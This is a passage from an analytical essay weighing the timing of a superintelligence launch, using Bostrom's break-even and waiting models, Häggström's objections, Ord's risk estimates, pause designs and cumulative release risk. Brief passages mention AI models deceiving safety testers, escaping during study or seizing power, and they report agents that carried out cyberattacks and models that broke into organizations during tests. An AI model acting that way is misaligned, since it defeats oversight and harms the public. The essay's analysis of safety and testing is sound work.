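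| Chance that a safe launch brings 1,400-year lives | Break-even risk if every year counts equally | Break-even risk with 3 percent discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 97 percent | 44 percent |
| 50 percent | 94 percent | 28 percent |
| 10 percent | 77 percent | 7 percent |
| 1 percent | 25 percent | 0.8 percent |

If every year of life counts equally, even a 1 percent chance of living 1,400 years would justify a 25 percent risk of death, so uncertainty about the cure hardly matters. Few people would take that bet. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, even with $10,000 added.

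With discounting, the chance of a cure has to be at least 14 percent to justify a 10 percent risk of extinction. But a discount rate of 3 percent is steep, since it makes a year of life a century from now worth about a twentieth of a year today. That is hard to defend if you expect to enjoy that year just as much. Both columns are extreme, and reasonable people could hold views anywhere between them.

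Bostrom's later models include discounting, better quality of life and a declining value for extra years. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tabulates the results with all three at middling values. If safety research makes no progress, launching is better than never launching at a 50 percent risk of extinction, but not at 80 percent. So the 97 percent limit no longer holds under more realistic assumptions, but the conclusion that a 10 percent risk is acceptable still does, as long as success reliably brings very long lives. When safety can improve, the models often favour a short delay.

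The comparison also depends on what medicine can do without superintelligence. If ordinary research or a narrower AI could provide the same 20 extra years, people would have 60 years either way, and longer life wouldn't justify any extra risk. Bostrom accepts that an anti-ageing breakthrough from another source would be a reason to wait much longer. But he doesn't estimate how likely one is, which is a serious gap because his argument depends heavily on deaths from ageing.

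The model also leaves out futures worse than death. Suppose a launch carries a 10 percent risk of extinction, a 5 percent risk of 1,400 miserable years, and an 85 percent chance of 1,400 good years. If a miserable year is as bad as a good year is good, launching would still look better, with an average of 1,120 good years after subtracting the bad ones. Someone who gives extreme suffering much more weight than happiness could reject the bet.

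### One operation for eight billion patients

Each surgical patient can decide whether to have an operation, but superintelligence would be a single operation on everybody. Suppose it would add five years to each person's life. An 80-year-old with nine years left should accept a risk of death of up to 36 percent, while a ten-year-old with 70 years left should accept no more than about 7 percent. At a risk of 10 percent, the 80-year-old gains and the child loses, but either both have the operation or neither does.

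If the gain is 20 years instead, the child's limit rises to 22 percent and both benefit at a 10 percent risk. The conflict between the old and the young therefore shrinks as the expected benefits grow. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would strengthen the case for hurrying.

Even if their interests agreed, that wouldn't amount to consent. Häggström, who compared Sam Altman to the taxi driver at the drawbridge, wrote *Full speed ahead!* as an angry reply to Bostrom. He complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent" and calls the omission shockingly elitist. Häggström wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

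Bostrom answered a similar complaint from a reader in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that somebody can still work out the tradeoffs to inform it. This is a fair defence of the calculation but a weaker one of the analogy, because consent is a large part of what makes risky surgery acceptable.

Patients also know more about their operation than people do about superintelligence, because a heart surgeon can usually tell them how many earlier patients died and how many recovered. The closest medical comparison to superintelligence is an experimental treatment, which doctors normally offer first to volunteers with few other options.

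### Whether people want the trade

Häggström doubts that people would accept Bostrom's bargain. He imagines asking the average person what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. He expects they would dismiss the question as crazy rather than answer 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent.

That may well be true, but Häggström cites no survey. People might also refuse because they doubt they would get the thousand years, rather than because they prefer a shorter life. Jones found that his own preferences allowed far more risk than he had expected. Others might find the same, or decide that the model left out something they care about.

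Some people may not want to live very long. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is bad, but living far beyond that adds little. A 30-year-old with this view would risk almost nothing for longer life, because they can already expect to reach 70. Bostrom replies that people who hold this view are probably thinking of old age as it is now, with illness, pain and loneliness. They might feel differently about being healthy at 150 with their friends still alive.

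Bostrom supports this reply with a 1998 study in which researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month. As Bostrom says, this shows that many very old and sick people still value their lives highly.

But the same answers count against a large gamble, because they show how much the patients valued the time they had. If someone would give up at most one month in 12 for excellent health, then by the break-even formula, better health alone would justify at most about an 8 percent risk of death. The study didn't measure what risk the patients would accept for centuries of extra life, so it can't settle the larger question.

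People also care about others, so a grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might prefer an earlier one for hers. Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. Häggström objects that he also cares about people who aren't born yet, which nobody in Bostrom's model does.

### The arithmetic of killing 97 percent

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the extinction risk in his model can also stand for the fraction of humanity that a launch kills. Some readers noticed that, by the simple model's arithmetic, somebody should then switch on a machine that would certainly kill 97 percent of people, chosen at random, and give the rest 1,400 years each. The average would be 42 years, two more than without the machine.

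Nearly everyone would call that mass murder. Replacing 97 percent with the plane story's 10 percent doesn't help much, since the machine would still kill 800 million people to lengthen the lives of the other 7.2 billion.

Bostrom replied that he meant to show only that launching raises life expectancy at any risk up to 97 percent, not that such a risk is acceptable. He gave two reasons for treating the cases differently. Killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and the lottery would leave the survivors and the dead with very unequal outcomes.

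The point about inequality is somewhat convincing, because in a launch everybody lives or dies together. The distinction between killing people and letting them die is less convincing. It might excuse a government that declines to ban AI, but the company that builds the AI would be doing the killing. And for anyone who cares about later generations, shared fate makes the launch worse, because a failed launch leaves nobody, while the machine leaves 240 million survivors who could rebuild.

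This objection shows that a rise in average life expectancy can't by itself justify an action when the number of deaths is enormous and the victims never agreed. Averages can still be useful, since the same sort of arithmetic supports childhood vaccines that carry a tiny risk.

### Only people now alive

The paper's most important assumption is in its subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, so whether anyone is born after the present generation makes no difference in his model.

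Even a little concern for future people changes the result. Bostrom earlier estimated that 10^16 people could still live on Earth. At 80 years each, that would be about 100 million years of future life for every person alive today. If humanity will have this future unless AI destroys it, the 100 million years count both for not building AI and for building it and surviving. The break-even risk then falls from 97 percent to about 1 in 74,000.

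Few people care about strangers in the distant future as much as about themselves, but even if a year of a future person's life counts for only one 8,000th as much as a year of a living person's, the limit is already just under 10 percent.

Bostrom told commenters that voters and governments act more as if they cared only about present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. He is probably right, but there are positions between those two. A government can spend most of its money on the living and still think human extinction would be a disaster beyond the deaths of the people alive at the time.

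Another commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that earlier generations could have reasoned in the same way. An ancient king might have had an elixir with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, a 10 percent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years and an 80 percent chance of doing nothing. If every year counts equally, his generation should take it. If nothing happens, the next generation should take the next elixir for the same reason. When an elixir finally has an effect, that effect is as likely to be extinction as longer life. Superintelligence is a more plausible cure than an elixir, but people who are certain to die will always have a reason to risk everything that comes after them.

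Bostrom admits most of these limits. He saved the impersonal view for later work, and writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions." He told commenters that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. Häggström objects that Bostrom can retreat to these qualifications whenever somebody attacks the paper, while other people use it to justify a race. He also thinks a philosopher is responsible for what he chooses to study now and what he postpones.

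Both have a point. Bostrom states his assumption openly, in the abstract and the subtitle. But in his conclusion he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that it is appropriate only if future people don't count. With that condition, the paper is a strong reply to people who claim that a 10 percent risk can't be in anyone's interest, but it doesn't show that humanity should accept such a risk.

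### Other threats to civilization

The calculation that included future people assumed that humanity has a long future if it avoids superintelligence. Something else could end that future, in which case refusing to build superintelligence would protect less than it seems to.

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known estimates of these dangers, which are his personal probabilities that each will cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (MichaelA, 2020) discusses the less familiar entries in Ord's list.

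| Danger | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| AI that doesn't share human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers of human origin | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers of human origin | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |

AI is the largest single danger on this list, three times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause an existential catastrophe and 100 times as likely as nuclear war. But the other dangers add up to about 9 percent, only slightly less than Ord's figure for AI.

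More than half of that 9 percent comes from the two vaguest entries. "Other" includes lasting dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. "Unforeseen" covers dangers nobody has thought of yet. Including them is sensible, but it is hard to say how an AI would protect humanity from them.

Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, and MichaelA suspects that the uncertainty is larger. A factor of three would put the risk from AI anywhere from about 3 to 30 percent, so Ord's estimates are too uncertain to show that the risk from AI, at 10 percent, is greater than the risk from the other dangers together, at 9 percent. Other people rank the dangers differently. Aaronson, for example, thought the other dangers together were much more likely than AI to cause an existential catastrophe this century.

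Ord's figure for AI also includes futures in which nobody builds a superintelligence, so the risk should be higher if somebody does. His figure for nuclear war excludes a war that killed a billion people if the survivors eventually rebuilt civilization.

### Changes since 2020

In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord declined to update his estimates because none had moved very far, but he described how each danger had changed.

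He thought the existential risk from climate change had fallen. The world was no longer heading for the highest modelled emissions, and scientists had also narrowed their estimates of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. The likely range had been 1.5 to 4.5 degrees for 40 years and was now 2.5 to 4. This made extreme warming less likely.

Nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian weapons was due to expire in February 2026, and a foundation that had provided about 45 percent of the money for work on nuclear peace had stopped funding it. Ord expected the number of warheads to grow. But his original estimate was low because scientists knew of no way for a war with the existing arsenals to kill everyone, and he didn't suggest that they had since found one.

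Ord saw changes for better and for worse in the risks from both pandemics and AI. Covid exposed how badly governments handle a global emergency, but scientists had several vaccines ready within a year, compared with a previous record of ten years. AI companies had begun to race each other, but governments were starting to take the danger seriously.

### Whether AI would remove these dangers

Bostrom hopes that a safe superintelligence could warn leaders about the effects of their decisions, help countries avoid war and counter new biological weapons. If it could, even people who care only about humanity's survival would have a reason to build it.

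A short calculation shows how large the other dangers must be to justify the risk. Let b be the background risk to civilization and a the risk from AI. Without AI, humanity survives with probability 1 − b. Suppose AI's only benefit is to remove the background risk completely. With AI, humanity then survives with probability 1 − a, so building it is better when

1 − a > 1 − b

which means that a has to be less than b. On Ord's figures, AI would have to carry a risk below 9 percent.

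That is the most favourable case for AI, in which AI removes every other danger. If AI removed only half of the 9 percent risk, the highest acceptable risk from AI would be 4.7 percent. If it protected people only from nuclear war and climate change, the limit would be about 0.2 percent.

AI could also make some other dangers worse. Ord explains how this might happen with engineered viruses. Very few people want to cause a catastrophic pandemic, and most of those who do lack the skill. They can learn it from language models, and the more people who can build such a virus, the more likely it is that one of them will want to. AI also speeds up biological research, which leaves less time to prepare for each new danger.

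Suppose AI doubled the risk from engineered pandemics and halved every other background risk. The total would rise from 9 to about 9.5 percent. Protection from other catastrophes would then be no reason to accept any risk from AI, although cures and wealth still might be.

Defenders of superintelligence can reply that existing models already spread dangerous knowledge, and that refusing to build better ones won't make people forget it. Bostrom makes the related point that a pause could prolong the world's exposure to dangers from weaker AI that more advanced AI could have reduced. This is a good reason not to assume that refusing would return the world to the way it was before AI. But people can defend themselves against pandemics without superintelligence. Ord recommends cleaner indoor air, germ-killing ultraviolet light, and genetic sequencing that can detect an unknown virus in wastewater.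 These measures would lower the background risk, so removing the risk that remains could justify accepting less risk from AI.

The risk from the other dangers also depends on the length of time considered. A *hazard rate* is the chance per year that a disaster happens, if it has not happened yet. If Ord's 9 percent were spread evenly over the century, the hazard rate would be about 0.09 percent. At that rate, the total risk would be less than 1 percent over ten years and would take about 112 years to reach 10 percent. Over a thousand years it would reach 61 percent, unless humanity found a way to reduce the dangers.

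If superintelligence would remove the other dangers humanity faces and nothing else could, someone who cares about the distant future has a reason not to give it up forever. Ord thinks better institutions and treaties could also reduce these dangers over several decades. Unlike a passenger who refuses to board, humanity would still be at risk if it refused to build superintelligence, but by his estimates the combined risk from everything else over a century is slightly lower than the risk from AI.

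## Delay, safer designs and repeated risks

The passenger at the gate can only board or refuse, but AI developers and governments can also build less dangerous systems, proceed in small steps and test each one, or wait while researchers make AI safer.

These options limit what the break-even risk can show. A patient may have good reason to accept an operation with a 30 percent risk of death but should postpone it if a much better surgeon arrives next month. Similarly, building superintelligence now might be better than never building it but worse than building it in five years.

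### The waiting rule

A delay can lower the risk from AI, but it leaves people exposed to other dangers for longer. Let p be the risk of catastrophe if somebody launches superintelligence after t years, and let b be the background hazard, the chance per year of dying or losing civilization before the launch. The chance of reaching a good future is then

e^(−bt) × (1 − p)

Here e^(−bt) is the chance of surviving the wait, and 1 − p is the chance that the launch succeeds. The formula ignores the value of the years spent waiting, which is reasonable only if success is worth far more than those years.

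An extra year of waiting lowers the chance of surviving the wait by about a fraction b. It raises the chance of a successful launch by a fraction equal to the fall in p divided by 1 − p. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

(yearly fall in AI risk) / (chance of success) > b

Suppose AI risk starts at 10 percent and halves every five years. At first it falls by about 1.4 percentage points a year, and dividing that by the 90 percent chance of success gives 1.5 percent a year. The table shows how long to wait at three levels of background hazard.

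| Yearly background hazard | What it represents | Best delay | AI risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | The end of civilization | 19 years | 0.7 percent |
| 0.8 percent | The share of people who now die each year | About four and a half years | 5 percent |
| 2.5 percent | The death rate in Bostrom's model | None | 10 percent |

The lowest hazard is close to Ord's estimates for all the dangers to civilization other than AI. The highest is a 2.5 percent annual death rate, which corresponds to an average of 40 more years of life per person. Two people can therefore agree on everything about AI and still disagree about when to launch it. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival should wait 19 years, while someone who uses the 2.5 percent death rate should launch at once.

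But an annual death rate of 2.5 percent overstates the harm of a short delay. Although it gives the right average lifespan, only 0.8 percent of people now die each year, because most people alive today will die when they are old. At the current death rate, even someone who cares only about present people should wait about four and a half years. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, whose yearly chance of dying is about 0.07 percent, should want to wait well over a decade.

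The rule comes from a simple model, posted on an online forum in 2021, of the risk of deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks. The model counts only humanity's chance of survival. Under the model, if the risk from AI falls by a tenth each year and the risk from other causes is 0.1 percent a year, humanity should wait until the risk from AI is about 1 percent. If the risk from other causes never falls, humanity should eventually launch AGI however dangerous it is, because something else will otherwise destroy humanity.

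The model also shows how safety research could backfire. A government that fears a nuclear attack might estimate its own background hazard at 1 percent a year, and would launch once AI risk fell to about 9 percent. If a new safety technique cut the risk from 12 to 6 percent, that government would launch immediately, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1 percent.

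### When short and long delays are best

Bostrom makes the same comparison in expected years of life. In his basic timing model, the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which safety work lowers it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch (2.5 percent) and m₁ after a successful one (0.07 percent). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is best. The formula gives these delays:

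| Risk of launching today | Risk falls 1 percent a year | Falls 10 percent a year | Falls 50 percent a year | Falls 90 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | None | None | 1.6 years | 1 year |
| 20 percent | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50 percent | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95 percent | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2 years |

Long delays are best when the risk is high and falls at a moderate or slow rate. If safety work reduces the risk very quickly, there is soon little reason to keep waiting. Waiting also makes little sense if progress is very slow, because people die during the delay while the risk barely falls.

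In the extreme case where safety work achieves nothing, launching at once is best at any risk below about 97 percent, the same limit as in Bostrom's launch-or-never model.

Bostrom then changes the assumptions. Giving less weight to distant years, or to each additional year of life, generally favours a longer delay. If life after the launch is much better than life now, an earlier launch is usually best. He advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. This is sensible, since the 2.5 percent death rate alone makes the models favour earlier launches than they should.

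### Moving fast, then pausing

The waiting rule applies only to the next small delay. Waiting through a year of little progress may still be worthwhile if much faster progress will follow. Bostrom thinks progress will probably speed up once the first AGI exists, because researchers could then test the actual system instead of guessing about it from weaker ones.

He divides the time after that point into stages. Safety work is extremely productive for some weeks or months and still fast for about a year. It slows over the next several years as researchers run out of easier problems, and after that progress is very slow. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years once the system exists and then deploy it.

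His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some scenarios, he would even speed up the work before AGI so that people reach the productive period sooner. The passenger would then hurry to the airport but spend a long time inspecting the plane before boarding.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) usually finds an early pause better. He models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models, and safety research. In his main scenario, which uses estimates from the AI Futures Project, it takes 18 months to get from AI that can do all software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost any mental task, and the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent.

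If the company pauses for a year at the start and moves its research computing to safety, the risk falls to 15 percent. An early pause remains best even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. Waiting until about the ninth month is better only if half of the early safety knowledge also becomes useless for later models, and even then the risk falls only from 30 to 27 percent.

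The disagreement depends largely on when AI becomes dangerous. Bostrom places the risk at launch, so researchers can safely study a finished system beforehand. Gan counts the danger of training and running each model, and three-quarters of the total risk comes in the last three months of development. If a superintelligence could escape while researchers were studying it, a pause that began only after it was built would come too late.

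Neither model shows which pause would work best in practice. Gan's figures follow from assumptions about how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, which nobody has measured.

### How a pause can fail

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's belief that an extra year or two, if companies used it for safety research, "could greatly reduce the risk". The formula for the waiting rule sets modest requirements for such a delay, if safety research works at all. If the risk starts at 10 percent, it must fall below 9.8 percent during a two-year delay to improve civilization's chances. To improve the average person's chance of living to see a good outcome, it must fall below about 8.6 percent at the current death rate, or 5.4 percent at Bostrom's rate.

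Safety research may not advance during a pause. Researchers might need stronger models to make progress, or companies might spend the time on better products. Gan considers rules that guarantee customers and safety research minimum shares of a company's computing power, which slows its other work. If safety research achieves nothing, these rules raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer with each dangerous model.

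A complete pause can have the opposite effect. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything, because the supply of computing power keeps growing and the company later passes through the most dangerous stages faster. That result assumes that moving twice as fast at most doubles the danger per month from each advance. If speed is more dangerous than that, the unused computing power could make the period after the pause worse, a problem AI researchers call an "overhang".

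Bad enforcement could also ruin a pause. Bostrom warns that work could move to less careful companies or countries, or into military projects if the rules exempt national security. Even honest companies might spend their time on paperwork that makes nobody safer. A government strong enough to enforce a global ban for decades might itself threaten freedom. It is also unclear how far rivals would respect a pause.

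A July 2026 proposal reported in Axios' *First look* (2026) calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, intended to make cheating harder. Companies in several countries would develop superintelligence slowly instead of racing in secret. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said the companies should reveal everything except their model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, so that outsiders could check what they were doing.

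A temporary pause could also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps deciding not to get into the cold water just yet. Even if nobody changes their mind, each new group of leaders may be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. People who think superintelligence could save lives or protect civilization would consider a permanent pause a large loss, but those who think it can never be safe would not.

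Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these failures is, so his list can't show that a pause would do more harm than good. Some of the problems have partial remedies. For example, a law could end the pause once AI passes certain tests, or require lawmakers to renew it every year. Bostrom sees fewer dangers when the leading company pauses voluntarily, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months, which may be too short for difficult safety research.

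### Getting the benefits from less dangerous AI

People may not need superintelligence for everything they hope to get from it. One alternative is specialised tools, such as AI that predicts the shapes of proteins but can't plan a cyberattack. Another is *non-agentic AI*, which answers questions but doesn't pursue goals by acting in the world.

Specialised AI tools already help to develop medicines without being superintelligent. In 2025 researchers published a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. AI tools had helped to find the protein it targets and to design the molecule. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest once-daily dose gained an average of about 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost about 20. The trial had only 71 patients, so researchers need larger trials to find out whether the drug works.

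In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed a non-agentic system called "Scientist AI". It would develop theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, but it would have no goals of its own. It could also estimate whether another AI agent's next action would cause harm, and block the action if the risk was too high. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, that year to develop the idea.

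The cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents in 2026 support Bengio's concern. An AI that only answered questions could not have carried them out by itself. According to The Indian Express, Amodei warned that within six to 12 months, more powerful agents could take over large numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

But it may be hard to keep such an AI non-agentic. Someone could repeatedly ask it what to do next and have a simple program carry out the answers. Companies also want agents because agents can finish a whole job without supervision, so a safer system that needs constant help might not sell. And a question-answering system could still give a terrorist dangerous advice.

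Specialised AI has its own dangers, since a system that designs medicines might also design poisons. Bostrom warns that such AI could spread the ability to make biological weapons or control swarms of drones. He also doubts that AI short of superintelligence will reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long trials. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that drug candidates typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in the United States and Europe. But a superintelligence's cures would also need trials unless regulators changed the rules.

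Safer tools that provided only some of the benefits of superintelligence would still weaken the case for taking a large risk. If people have 40 years left and only superintelligence could add another 20, the break-even risk is 33 percent. If safer tools could add 15 of those 20 years, people would have 55 years without superintelligence and 60 with it. The break-even risk would then be 1 − 55/60, or about 8 percent, so a 10 percent risk would no longer be acceptable.

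Better medicine would also lower the risk of dying while waiting. Bostrom imagines that medical advances will soon cut deaths from ageing by 90 percent. People could then wait 50 years for superintelligence with a lower risk of death than they now face over ten years. In the waiting-rule example, cutting the yearly death rate from 2.5 to 0.25 percent would increase the best delay from zero to about 12 years. Someone who wants to live long enough to benefit from superintelligence therefore has a strong reason to support narrower medical AI first.

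### A 2 percent risk at every release

The plane in the thought experiment makes one flight, but AI companies release new models every few months. Häggström warns that if a 2 percent risk of extinction is acceptable for one model, companies might accept it for the next one too. At 2 percent per release, extinction would become more likely than not after a few dozen releases.

If each release carries a separate 2 percent risk, the chance of surviving n releases is 0.98^n, which is about 82 percent for ten releases. The total risk passes 50 percent at the 35th release. At 10 percent per release, it passes 50 percent at the seventh.

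Häggström is responding to Aaronson's Faust parameter of 2 percent, which is the total risk Aaronson would accept, not a risk he would accept anew with each model. To keep the total to 2 percent over 35 releases, each release could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700.

The same problem affects limits on monthly risk. One AI Futures Project proposal would let each leading AI company run a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe per month. If three companies each ran the full 1 percent, the total risk would be about 30 percent in a year. In Gan's scenario, the monthly limit is slightly looser and development lasts 30 months, so the limit alone guarantees only that the total risk stays below about 77 percent. The risk can be much lower, because companies would reach the limit only with their most dangerous models. One of Gan's safest plans leaves a total risk of 8 percent. But a regulator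 who wants to keep the total low should limit the total as well as the monthly rate.

The calculation for 35 releases is correct only if each new model still carries a 2 percent risk after the earlier ones have done no harm. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a training method makes every model try to seize power immediately, and a 98 percent chance that it never does. One harmless release would then show that the method is safe, so the total risk would stay at 2 percent however many models followed. Minor updates to the same model may share their risk in this way.

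The total risk can also stay low if developers learn from each release. If they halve the risk every time, from 2 percent to 1 percent to 0.5 percent and so on, the total never exceeds 4 percent.

The risk could just as easily grow, because each model is more capable than the last. Suppose the risk from a release starts at 0.1 percent and rises by half each time. The cumulative risk is about 11 percent after ten releases, but it passes 50 percent at the 15th. The first ten models would probably do no harm, and people might wrongly conclude that the next five were safe. A long safe record is much better evidence of safety for airliners, because today's flight uses nearly the same kind of plane as yesterday's.

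### Inspecting the plane before boarding

Releasing AI in steps is safer if a bad result at one step can stop the next. Bostrom models this with a system whose risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Before any test, the average risk is 50 percent. The chance of failing a test equals the system's true risk, so a system with a 20 percent risk passes four times out of five.

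Bayes' rule gives more weight to the risk levels that best predict the test result, so one pass lowers the estimated risk to about 20 percent. A second pass lowers it to 12 percent, even if nobody has improved the system in between. Repeated failures raise the estimate and are a reason to keep working. Developers who follow this policy launch early if the tests go well and wait if they don't, instead of choosing a launch date in advance.

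Amodei's proposal to model AI regulation on the FAA is closer to certifying an aircraft than to deciding whether to board one. Outside experts would test the most powerful models for dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other dangers worse. The government could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. If the experts found a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, the government would block the model, and the public would never have to decide whether to accept that risk.

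However, the tests may be unreliable. Häggström points out that no finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter, and that people kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. He also sees a circular problem, because the tests are meaningful only if the model isn't deceiving the testers, and deception is one of the things the testers need to detect.

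Testing before release can also come too late. The Claude models that broke into real organizations did so during tests, whereas a plane can't crash into a city while engineers inspect it on the ground. Amodei expects that the most powerful AI may eventually resemble material for nuclear weapons more than airplanes, and that stricter rules may then be necessary. His later plan to place outside evaluators permanently inside AI companies would partly address the problem of late testing, because the evaluators could examine a model's training while it was under way.
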